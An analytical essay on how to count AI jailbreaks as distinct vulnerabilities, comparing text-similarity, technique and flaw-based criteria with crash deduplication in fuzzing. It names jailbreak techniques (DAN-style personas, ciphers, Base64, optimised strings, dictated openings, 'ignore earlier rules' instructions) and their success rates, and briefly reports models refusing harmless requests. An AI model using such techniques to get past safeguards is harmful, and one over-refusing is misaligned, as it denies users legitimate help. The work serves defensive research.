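# When Two Jailbreaks Count as the Same Vulnerability

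## Jailbreaks, the safeguards they defeat, and the problem of counting them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers don't want them to explain how to make a nerve agent or to write ransomware, and a plain request for either will usually fail. But people sometimes succeed by presenting the request as fiction, encoding it, or hiding it in a long document.

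*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) defines a jailbreak as a change to the prompt that makes a model give a harmful response it previously refused to give. This definition requires an initial refusal, so it excludes cases like those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

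People have reported thousands of jailbreaks. The number of separate weaknesses they exploit depends on when two jailbreaks count as the same.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

A safeguard is any layer that blocks harmful use. In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release to decline certain requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, screen the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and stop the exchange if something looks dangerous. Anthropic adds access controls and offline monitoring to these layers for its Claude Fable 5 model. OpenAI describes similar safeguards for its Astra model and says that new training techniques strengthened the refusal layer in particular. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

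Layered safeguards complicate the counting because one successful prompt can arguably exploit two flaws. Suppose a user writes a request in a cipher and gets the answer back in the same cipher. A classifier that can't read the cipher will let both through, a risk UK AISI points out for systems whose monitoring model is weaker than the model it monitors. But for the jailbreak to work, the main model also has to understand the cipher and fail to refuse.

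Stricter safeguards also cause more false refusals, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It acknowledged that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. A model that refused everything would have no jailbreaks to count, so a developer's claim to have fixed a jailbreak means little unless it also reports the false refusals that the fix caused.

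Few jailbreaks work every time, so they are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the blocked output. Ball and colleagues computed this rate for 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, using small open models of the time. On Vicuna 13B, one of these models, an evil role-play persona succeeded on 97% of requests, while a poem-based framing succeeded on 33%.

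A person or program has to judge whether each answer shows a successful jailbreak, and these judges differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated evaluators with human labels and found that their agreement with the labels varied substantially, even when the evaluators shared an underlying judge model. With each false positive, a failed attack is reported as a success. The set of successful jailbreaks is therefore somewhat uncertain before anyone decides which ones exploit the same vulnerability.

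### Prompt, technique and flaw

Reports of jailbreaks often conflate three things that need separate names. The prompt is the exact input someone sent. The technique is the reusable method behind it. The flaw is the property of the model or its safeguards that let the jailbreak work.

When a user hides a request inside a short story, the story is the prompt and wrapping requests in fiction is the technique. The flaw is whatever makes the model answer the request in a story when it would refuse the same request asked directly. The refusal training may have included too few stories, or the cause may be something else. Anyone can read the prompt, and an experienced reader can usually name the technique, but finding the flaw takes experiments, and people may still disagree about what the flaw is.

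Counts at these levels can differ greatly, and none of the figures below is a count of flaws. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques from public sources and their own work for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the safety non-profit FAR.AI. Valid combinations of these techniques yield more than 100 million distinct variants. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attempts on two Anthropic models, all from four families of automated attack applied to 7,826 harmful requests.

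Testers of safeguards care most about techniques that work repeatedly. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the leading labs' safeguards, Davies likens it to a recipe, as opposed to a single bad output. But testers can have the attacker's recipe without knowing what is wrong with the model.

Reporting forms have the same gap. 0DIN is a programme that pays outsiders who find weaknesses in generative AI. Its *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* teaches them to distinguish the security boundary they broke, their overall strategy and their specific technique. Two reports that agree on all three are good candidates for a match, but these categories describe the attack and the rule it broke without explaining why the attack worked on the model.

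### Who needs a count

Bounty programs pay per finding, so they need a rule for rejecting a second claim on the same jailbreak. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, and Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). At those prices, somebody will submit the same trick twice with superficial changes.

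Developers have limited engineering time to fix jailbreaks. OpenAI says in its account of GPT-5.6 that it reproduces jailbreaks as people report them, mitigates them and tests again. Deduplication means sorting reports so that each flaw counts once, and developers need it to know whether five hundred reports require five hundred fixes or only five. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report form partly to help with this sorting and partly to identify flaws that carry over from one system to another.

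Benchmark authors have a subtler problem, which Timm and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary models. Testers find ten working jailbreaks against each, but the ten are minor variations of a single technique on the first model and ten different approaches on the second. The second model is more exposed, even though both have the same raw score.

In tests by Timm and colleagues, random combinations of techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) chose the combinations, the totals rose to 385 and 231, from half as many candidates. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than found new kinds of vulnerability. Their evidence is that the two methods' success rates rose and fell together across models and subject areas, with a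 rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation is suggestive, but two different sets of flaws could also produce it.

UK AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it compared systems by the effort required. One model took ten minutes of expert time, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. The Decoder reported that in 2026 UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Measuring effort in hours avoids having to decide which jailbreaks are distinct, but some reports still give counts. VentureBeat credited UK AISI with seven universal exploits of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent over four rounds of testing, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria for counting exploits as separate.

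In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want an independent body to publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long developers take to fix them. Officials already act with less information than this. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose severity "remains contested", the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote at the time.

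### Six reports

Suppose six people each report a jailbreak of the same model. All six got it to answer the same request, which it refuses when asked plainly.

| Report | Type of jailbreak |
|---|---|
| R1 | A role-play persona |
| R2 | R1's persona, reworded and translated into another language |
| R3 | The request in a cipher |
| R4 | The request in a different cipher |
| R5 | The request followed by an optimised string of meaningless characters |
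| R6 | R1's persona wrapped around R3's cipher |

R5 looks the strangest, but real jailbreaks use strings like it. Ball and colleagues tested such strings, which a search algorithm generates, and measured an 86% success rate on Vicuna 13B. R6 is probably closest to everyday practice, since Timm and colleagues observe that attackers usually combine several techniques in one jailbreak.

### Why a similarity score is not enough

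To count flaws by sorting reports into groups, one needs what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. This is a relation with three properties, here written for "exploits the same flaw as":

- It is reflexive: every report exploits the same flaw as itself.
- It is symmetric: if R1 exploits the same flaw as R2, then R2 exploits the same flaw as R1.
- It is transitive: if R1 matches R2, and R2 matches some further report, then R1 matches that report as well.

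A relation with all three properties puts every report into exactly one group, and the count is the number of groups. "Born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation among people, but "born within a year of" is not, because a chain of people each born a few months after the last can span a century.

Similarity behaves like the second example. To score how similar two jailbreaks are, Timm and colleagues first set aside any technique common to every candidate, then divide the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either. R1 uses a persona, R3 uses a cipher and R6 uses both. R1 and R6 share one technique out of two, so they score ½, as do R3 and R6. R1 and R3 share nothing and score 0.

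Suppose a bounty payer treats any score of ½ or more as "the same". R1 is then the same as R6, and R6 is the same as R3, but R1 is not the same as R3. The payer can put all three in one group because R6 links them. If the payer instead requires every pair within a group to match, there are two groups, and no good reason to put R6 with R1 rather than R3. A threshold above ½ gives three groups, so the same scores can produce a count of one, two or three.

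Timm and colleagues don't sort at all. They compute an effective number of jailbreaks,

N = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw),

where w lists a weight for each jailbreak, reflecting how likely it is to pass their tests, and R is the table of similarity scores. With equal weights for R1, R3 and R6, the top of the fraction is 3² = 9. The bottom is the sum of all nine entries in the table, which is 5. The result is 1.8. As a discount for near-duplicates in an estimate of what an attack costs, which is the use they make of it, that is perfectly sensible. A bounty payer with three invoices can do less with it.

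R6 raises a further difficulty that a better score would not remove. Suppose the persona exploits one flaw and the cipher another, and R6 needs both. Then R6 shares a flaw with R1 and with R3, but R1 and R3 have none in common, so "shares a flaw with" is not transitive. "Exploits exactly the same flaws as" is an equivalence relation, but grouping reports by it gives three groups for two flaws. Anyone who wants to count flaws by counting groups must first split combined attacks into their components.

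### Two ways to get the count wrong

A criterion of sameness is a rule for deciding whether two jailbreaks exploit one flaw. It can fail in either direction.

Over-splitting, or counting one flaw as two, is a familiar problem in software security. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automated system that finds and patches vulnerabilities. The system treats two crashes as duplicates when they occur at the same line of the same file, but one vulnerability can cause crashes at different lines, and this rule would count it twice. To catch such cases, the system gives pairs of crash reports to three language models and merges a pair if at least two of them judge it redundant. Checking by hand would be more reliable, but *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well models find bugs, counts distinct crash signatures because analyzing every finding manually is impractical.

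Over-merging counts two flaws as one. For example, a hurried reviewer might group R3, the cipher, with R5, the optimised string, because both look like gibberish. But the cipher may have got through because a classifier couldn't decode it, and the optimised string because it disrupted the model's refusal training. In that case, teaching the classifier to read ciphers would stop R3 but not R5, and the developer would wrongly mark both as fixed.

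### The candidates

There are five competing criteria for when two jailbreaks count as the same vulnerability. The wording criterion treats them as the same if their texts are close enough. The technique criterion treats them as the same if an attacker built them in the same way, even if the wording differs. A third criterion is whether they change the model's internal computation in the same way, and Ball and colleagues suggest this may be true even of types that look nothing alike. The repair criterion, which comes from software security, treats two flaws as separate if a developer can fix each without fixing the other. The last criterion is what the attacker gains, so two jailbreaks match if they unblock the same harmful capabilities.

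Sceptics of all five argue that jailbreaks are many ways to exploit one general weakness rather than separate flaws, so any count reflects where somebody chose to draw the lines.

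## Same wording: counting by similarity of text

The wording criterion compares the text of the prompts. It is the easiest of the five criteria to apply, and several published groupings of jailbreaks use some version of it, though few people would defend it as a definition of a flaw.

### The case for comparing text

A bounty program can compare the text of a newly reported prompt with every earlier report in seconds, for almost no money. The comparison doesn't require running the prompt on a model, so it produces no harmful output.

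Comparing text also works on closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, considered grouping attacks by their effect on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They settled for text because activations are available only for open models.

Perhaps the best argument for counting by text similarity is that anyone can check the result. Two people with the same prompts, software and settings will normally get the same count. If a bounty hunter disputes a rejection, those running the bounty program can cite a similarity score instead of a reviewer's opinion.

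The strictest version, exact matching, is hard to dispute. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects malicious "skills", which are packaged instructions for AI agents. Exact matching removed 852 redundant records, about a tenth of the core collection, and ignoring differences in spacing and line endings merged only 23 more. The benchmark also groups skills by structure, but it keeps these levels separate and doesn't treat any of them as the definition of "same attack".

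### From prompts to a count

Exact matching fails as soon as someone changes a word, so most methods measure degrees of similarity. An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A program then compares each pair of vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector a. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and a · b is 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

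Someone then has to set a similarity threshold. A clustering algorithm groups the prompts whose similarity exceeds it, and the number of groups is the vulnerability count.

Depending on the threshold, the six sample reports could give any count from two to six. Suppose the algorithm merges two groups whenever any report in one and any report in the other have a similarity score that reaches the threshold. In this invented example, R1 and R6, which use the same persona, score 0.82. The two ciphers, R3 and R4, score 0.70. R1 and its translation, R2, score 0.60, R3 and R6 score 0.52, and every other pair scores below 0.4.

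| Threshold | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | {R1}, {R2}, {R3}, {R4}, {R5}, {R6} | 6 |
| 0.75 | {R1, R6}, {R2}, {R3}, {R4}, {R5} | 5 |
| 0.65 | {R1, R6}, {R2}, {R3, R4}, {R5} | 4 |
| 0.55 | {R1, R2, R6}, {R3, R4}, {R5} | 3 |
| 0.45 | {R1, R2, R3, R4, R6}, {R5} | 2 |

Nothing in the scores makes one row correct.

Real counts also change with the threshold, though usually by less. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) clusters neural network failures by activations rather than text, but the threshold works the same way. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one testing tool's count from 5,910 to 6,590. The same two tools found the most clusters at every threshold tested, so counts can still be used to compare tools fairly even when the threshold is arbitrary.

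### What happened when software testers checked

Software testers faced this problem long before chatbot jailbreaks existed. Code scanners repeat the same warning across many versions of a program. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) describes merging these repeats by comparing their text, with a threshold of 0.95 on the same overlap ratio that Timm and colleagues apply to techniques.

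Fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, can produce thousands of crashes from one bug. Many of them group crashes by stack hashing. The call stack lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, most recent first. The fuzzer computes a short value, called a hash, from the first few entries and treats crashes with the same hash as one bug.

The number of entries hashed acts as the threshold. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a faulty function corrupts a piece of text and passes it to a second function, which passes it to a third, where the program crashes. Two parts of the program can call the faulty function. Hashing the top three entries gives the correct count of one bug. Hashing five includes the caller, so the count is two. Hashing only two leaves out the faulty function, which would merge this bug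 with any other that corrupts the same text earlier on.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, pointed out that stack hashing assumes similar crashes come from similar bugs, and reported no known direct test of that assumption. Klees and colleagues tested it directly that same year.

They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a utility whose developers had since fixed most of the bugs. They then built 812 versions from the program's later history and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on each. When an input stopped causing a crash, they attributed its earlier crashes to the bug that the new version had fixed. They also read each fix to make sure it repaired only one thing, and split one batch of changes into five fixes.

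Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes. AFL, a popular fuzzer, identified duplicates by which parts of the code each input reached, and it classed all 57,142 crashes as "unique", overstating the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashing with three entries was much closer, but it still gave 595 hashes for nine bugs, an overcount by a factor of 66.

The over-splitting was very uneven. One bug produced 362 hashes, while another produced a single hash for all 568 of its inputs. The hashes also over-merged, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to discard duplicates. About 16% of them appeared under more than one bug, and one bug had no hash of its own. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have lost that bug completely, even though there were far more hashes than bugs.

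The errors also affected comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast, a newer fuzzer, found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, a highly significant difference (p = 10⁻¹⁰). But it found only slightly more actual bugs, and that difference fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.066). The leaders in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* kept their lead when the threshold changed, but they might not keep it if the underlying bugs were counted.

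This result comes from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way, although they cite an experiment by van Tonder and colleagues on different programs that also found overcounting. There is reason to expect worse overcounting for jailbreaks, because the text of a prompt records only what the attacker typed and, unlike a call stack, doesn't show what the faulty system was doing.

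Crash researchers have since started using text embeddings too. In *GPTrace*, Herter and Açilan (2025) cluster crashes by embedding the data a program leaves behind when it fails. They tested the method on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, with 50 known labels to check against. Researchers who have clustered jailbreaks had much weaker checks.

### Clusterings of real jailbreaks

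Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and converted this to a similarity score. They then linked the pairs that scored above 0.5, which were less than half a percent of the nearly one million pairs. An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups found 131 "communities", over 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts.

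Three other algorithms gave 127, 130 and 140 communities. Shen and colleagues chose the algorithm with the highest modularity, which measures how much denser the links are inside communities than chance would produce. They then read the prompts in the eleven largest communities and named each community. Modularity is a reasonable way to choose an algorithm, but it is calculated from the same text similarities as the communities, so it can't show that the prompts in a community exploit the same flaw.

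The communities don't correspond neatly to techniques either. DAN, a persona that supposedly can "do anything now", is among the ten most characteristic keywords of four of the eleven large communities. The "Advanced" community combines several techniques in one long prompt, including instructions to ignore earlier rules and a fake developer mode.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports a far larger number. GPT-4 listed the tactics in each of 16,854 harmful queries from logs of real chatbot conversations and wrote a definition for every new one, which gave 105,438 tactics in all. Clustering the definitions by embedding, with a threshold of 0.75, reduced these to 5,688.

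WildTeaming's count is about forty times the 131 groups that Shen and colleagues found because the two studies grouped different things, not because jailbreaks had become that much more varied. Shen and colleagues grouped whole prompts, while WildTeaming grouped the tactics inside prompts, at about six per query. WildTeaming also compared descriptions of the tactics instead of the attackers' own words, because tactics with very different names sometimes had the same definition, so its count is partly a count of techniques. The clusters depend on GPT-4's definitions and a fixed similarity threshold, and the clustering did not test whether two tactics in a cluster get past the same safeguard.

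WildTeaming also generates attacks, and its evaluation shows how much a similarity threshold can matter. On Vicuna 7B, a small open model, it succeeded on 93.1% of harmful requests, slightly less than the 94.3% for PAIR, an older automated method. But when each method had to find up to five different attacks per request within 30 tries, WildTeaming led, averaging 88.1% to PAIR's 59.5%. Attacks counted as different if their similarity was below 0.75. That threshold fell between the average similarities of the two methods' first five successful attacks, which were 0.722 for WildTeaming and 0.790 for PAIR. WildTeaming's attacks were more varied on average, but a threshold of 0.70 or 0.80 might have given a very different gap.

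Wang and colleagues deal with a problem that these methods leave alone, which is that a prompt's text includes the harmful request as well as the jailbreak around it. Their system, JailExpert, embeds the plain request I and the full jailbreak prompt J, then subtracts one from the other:

Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I)

Φ is the embedding model, and Δ is called semantic drift. If two people put different requests into the same template, the full prompts will differ in topic but should have similar drift. The idea comes from Ball and colleagues, who did the same subtraction with activations.

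Wang and colleagues name the silhouette score as their measure of the groups' quality. It compares each item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. They also plot attacks from known methods and find that the drift separates them. The system uses the groups to choose which attack to try next, and it succeeded on an average of 90% of requests across seven models, compared with 73% for the best rival. So the groups may well be useful to an attacker. But none of the four experiments that remove a component of the system used a different grouping rule. An attacker can also benefit from a grouping that has little to do with the number of flaws.

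In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 125 harmful requests with 912 sets of strategies to make 114,000 jailbreak prompts. They clustered the plain requests, not the finished jailbreaks, and set the number of clusters at 14 in advance to match the 14 categories of cyberattack that six language models had assigned by vote. They conclude that the clusters validate the categories, since several categories each fall almost entirely into one cluster.

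The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. All 912 password-cracking entries are in one cluster, but there are also exactly 912 strategy sets, so the entries are probably a single request counted 912 times. Malware, the largest category, is spread over 13 of the 14 clusters. The votes are also an unreliable standard, since agreement among the six models scored only 0.053 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although it was much higher within most categories. In any case, these clusters sort prompts by what the attacker asked for, and the six sample reports all ask for the same thing, so this method would put them in one group.

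### Where wording and flaws come apart

Counting by text similarity works well when prompts differ only by small edits. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, more than 70% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had success rates below 10%. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. This suggests that the update had mainly taught the system to recognise known texts. If so, the original and edited prompts exploit one flaw that OpenAI had only partly patched, and text similarity would correctly group them together.

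Translations are harder to match because they share so little text with the original. R2 is R1's persona in another language, and the two have almost nothing in common character by character. Embedding models can do better if they were trained on many languages, but not all of them were. Hossain and colleagues measured how close several kinds of attack stay to the original request. ZULU, a method that translates the request, judging by its name, averaged between 0.14 and 0.20 depending on the target model. Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, averaged 0.10 to 0.12. These scores compare attacks with requests, not with each other, but they show how much of a text's meaning an embedding can lose. If translations are counted as separate findings, someone paid per finding could use a translation program to turn one jailbreak into twenty.

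Shared boilerplate causes the opposite error. Many attackers start from the same popular template and change what goes inside it. AutoDAN, an automated method that starts from human-written jailbreaks, produced successful attacks on Vicuna 7B with an average similarity of 0.969, even though they were for different requests. The average for PAIR was 0.530. AutoDAN's attacks were therefore less varied in wording, but *WildTeaming at Scale* found 36 distinct tactics in them and only 27 in PAIR's.

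The same thing happens with software. *GraftyVul* (2026) notes that embeddings of code mostly group it by programming language and syntax, not by how the vulnerability works. On one dataset, embedding written summaries of the vulnerabilities instead raised the chance that a related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair from 62% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. But a person or model has to understand each vulnerability before summarising it. The comparison therefore takes more work, and a reviewer who disputes the count has to dispute the summaries.

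Optimised strings like the one in R5 have no meaning to compare. Perplexity is one way to measure this. It is higher the less probable a text is according to a language model. On Vicuna 7B, attacks from GCG, a method that searches for such strings, had a perplexity of about 4,060, compared with about 9 for WildTeaming's readable prompts.

Comparing characters doesn't help, because a search can return strings that look nothing alike but work for the same reason. Embedding the whole prompt mostly captures the request, which remains in plain language. Hossain and colleagues found that GCG prompts had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.81 to the original request. If the string is what defeats the safeguard, comparing embeddings can therefore wrongly group unrelated strings attached to the same request, or count one string attached to two requests as two attacks.

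### Text matching as a first filter

Even if all this is true, defenders of text matching can reply that they only want to give people fewer cases to review. The crash-sorting system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* already works this way. It is more cautious with patches, because several different ones may be valid attempts to fix the same vulnerability. It discards patches as duplicates only when they differ by fewer than ten character edits, and keeps up to five for each vulnerability.

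A bounty program could do the same with jailbreaks by setting a strict threshold, merging only near-copies and having people read the rest. It would accept some over-splitting, and the extra work for reviewers, to avoid over-merging.

This is a good reply, and for large numbers of reports there may be no practical alternative. In five cases in the cxxfilt experiment, though, a bug showed up in only one crash, and that crash had the same hash as crashes from other bugs. Klees and colleagues point out that deduplication would have thrown away the evidence of these bugs. A program might catch such cases if it keeps merged reports together instead of deleting them, and tries them all again after a fix. It still shouldn't publish the number of groups as the number of flaws.

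### The six reports

With a strict threshold, R1 and R6 are grouped together because the persona makes up most of the text in both. R2 is separate because it is in another language. R3 and R4 encode the same request, but their ciphers leave few characters in common. R5 shares only the request with R1, and most of R1's text is the persona. The wording criterion therefore counts five flaws: {R1, R6}, {R2}, {R3}, {R4} and {R5}.

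## Same technique: counting by how the attack is built

The technique criterion compares methods, so two prompts that wrap a request in a persona count as one vulnerability even if they have no words in common. People who work on jailbreaks usually talk about them this way, and the criterion handles the rewording that makes text matching fail. But a method can be described broadly or in detail, and published schemes list anywhere from two kinds of jailbreak to several thousand.

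### Two causes

The best-known coarse scheme has two categories. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to how developers train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The first proposed cause is competing objectives. The goals of training can conflict, and some prompts force the model to choose between refusing and doing something else it has strongly learned to do. For example, one type of attack dictates how the answer must begin. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and once it has begun agreeably, it is unlikely to refuse.

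The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a large model may have learned to read Base64 during pretraining without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. Another attack sets rules that make a refusal hard to phrase, and reversing those rules cut its success rate from 25% to zero. So these attacks don't work merely because they make the prompt longer or stranger. The samples are small, though, and the drop from 22% to 6% is a difference between seven requests and two.

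Base64 encoding, Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization, seems to owe some of its success to the mechanism behind the dictated opening, an example of competing objectives. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time, encoding only the answer 6%, and encoding both 34%. The researchers infer that the words the model has already produced help determine whether it refuses, which the dictated opening also exploits.

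Two is too low a count for anyone repairing a model. Wei and colleagues attribute role-play jailbreaks to competing objectives. Two popular role-play jailbreaks succeeded on 75% and 53% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. But other attacks attributed to the same cause still worked on Claude. The rules against refusing succeeded on 16% of requests, and a restriction on writing style succeeded on 25%. Anthropic had apparently fixed one technique without fixing the cause. It may also have gone too far, since Claude refused even a harmless request inside the role-play prompts.

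Later writers have added categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both causes and adds a category for failures of adversarial robustness and another for mixed attacks.

### How catalogues apply the criterion

0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* places each technique under a strategy, which is the high-level plan the technique serves, and places each strategy under a broad category. 0DIN based the scheme on a study of the people who attack language models, not on how the models fail.

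0DIN also doesn't treat matching labels as proof of a duplicate. Its *Reports* page describes a catalogue in which each row is one disclosed jailbreak or model weakness, and readers can filter the rows by category, strategy and technique. Ten reports with the same three labels can occupy ten rows. This seems wise, because a label that helps someone find related reports can be too broad for deciding who gets paid.

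Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (2026), object to most earlier schemes because they sort attacks by how someone carries them out and say little about why they succeed. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 43 methods from 36 papers and gave each two sets of labels. The operational set covers practical matters, such as how many queries an attack needs and whether its prompts read naturally. The technical set names the weakness that the attack exploits, of which there are four types:

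- Out-of-distribution attacks use languages or formats that are rare in the training data.
- Implicit pattern attacks use human-like habits that the model learned in training, such as deferring to authority.
- Attention dilution attacks draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of the prompt.
- Prefix dependency attacks exploit the model's tendency to continue from what it has already written without reconsidering it.

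Zhou and colleagues give each type a formula. For attention dilution it includes

D = (length of the full prompt ÷ length of the original request) × (attention on distracting text ÷ attention on harmful text)

Attention here means the weights a model assigns to each part of its input. If a 20-word request sits inside a 400-word prompt, the first ratio is 20. If the model also gives the distracting text four times as much attention as the harmful text, D is 80.

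Three people assigned the labels by comparing published descriptions of each attack with the definitions, not by taking such measurements. According to the survey, current tools can't directly measure some of the quantities in its formulas. The resulting labels are sometimes odd. GCG, which searches for strings of meaningless characters, sensibly gets a prefix dependency label, but it also gets the label for human-like habits, apparently because that category has a "search-based" subtype. This second label sorts GCG by manipulation, which the scheme was meant to replace. Testing whether the scheme's four types match different processes inside a model would take experiments on activations.

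The schemes also disagree about which techniques belong together. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website into ten patterns and three broader types. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, reconciled many earlier schemes into seven families. The table shows where four schemes put three common techniques. For Zhou and colleagues' scheme, it uses the labels of one representative attack per technique.

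| Scheme | Role play | Translation | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization |
| Liu and colleagues | Pretending | Attention shifting | No pattern listed |
| Zhou and colleagues | Implicit pattern, attention dilution | Out-of-distribution, implicit pattern | Out-of-distribution, attention dilution |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fiction | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation |

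A translated request and an encoded one count as exploiting the same weakness under two of these schemes. Zhou and colleagues give them one shared label and one that differs, so whether they count as the same technique depends on whether a partial match is enough.

### Most attacks combine techniques

The main difficulty with this criterion is that an attack using two techniques belongs in two groups. Such attacks are common in every collection that labels more than one technique per attack.

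Pretending appeared in 97% of the prompts that Liu and colleagues studied, including most of those that shifted attention or claimed special privileges. The ten patterns overlap even more. The reported numbers of attempts imply that the 78 prompts received 156 pattern labels, an average of two each. Seventy prompts asked the model to play a character and 62 asked it to assume responsibility for its answers, so at least 54 did both. These two patterns had similar success rates, 87% and 88%, as we would expect when they come largely from the same prompts. The figures therefore don't show whether the two patterns exploit the same flaw.

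Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian-English model for two hours each, then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations using seven families of technique. In 110 conversations the students used no technique, and the rest received 2,296 family labels in total. Role play appeared in 331 conversations, but the technique used most often on its own (51 cases) was presenting the request in a harmless context such as research.

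In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 31 of the 43 methods exploit more than one of the four weaknesses. The survey groups methods by their main weakness, which gives four groups. Grouping them by their exact set of weaknesses gives ten. Zhou and colleagues note that there is no principled way to say how much of an attack's success comes from each mechanism, so choosing a main weakness is partly a matter of judgment.

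Some catalogues allow only one label per attack. The *Jailbreak Taxonomy* by Chu and colleagues, for example, puts an attack named "Combination" under obfuscation. This keeps the groups from overlapping, but the label leaves out the other techniques the attack combines.

Another approach is to record which attacks build on which others. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 28 attacks and draws dependency graphs for two families of automated methods. One family mutates the prompts that have come closest to working, and the other has a second language model revise the prompt after each failure. An arrow from one method to another means the second improves on the first, and the graph records which step it improves.

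Such a graph shows that a supposedly new attack may differ from an older one only in how it chooses its starting prompts. But an attack derived from another isn't necessarily the same technique, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one. Lu and colleagues left out variants that differ only in details such as settings, because they considered the effect on jailbreaking trivial. This in effect counts those variants as the same technique, based on a judgment about which differences are trivial.

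The graphs also show that "how the attack is built" is ambiguous. It can mean the process that found a prompt or how the prompt persuades the model. An automated search might return a role-play prompt that a person could have written by hand. If the process defines the technique, the two prompts use different techniques even when their text is identical. For counting flaws, the technique has to be something in the prompt.

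### Replacing labels with components

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes counting the skills used in attacks instead of sorting the attacks themselves. A skill is a reusable move within an attack, such as adopting a persona. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of skills from earlier ones. The study covers 32 attack papers published over two years.

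An automated pipeline first extracts the skills from the attacks. Many are near-duplicates under different names, so the pipeline compresses them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, called primitives. Language models write a readable description of each primitive. The study then tests how well a few primitives can account for attacks that weren't used to build the dictionary.

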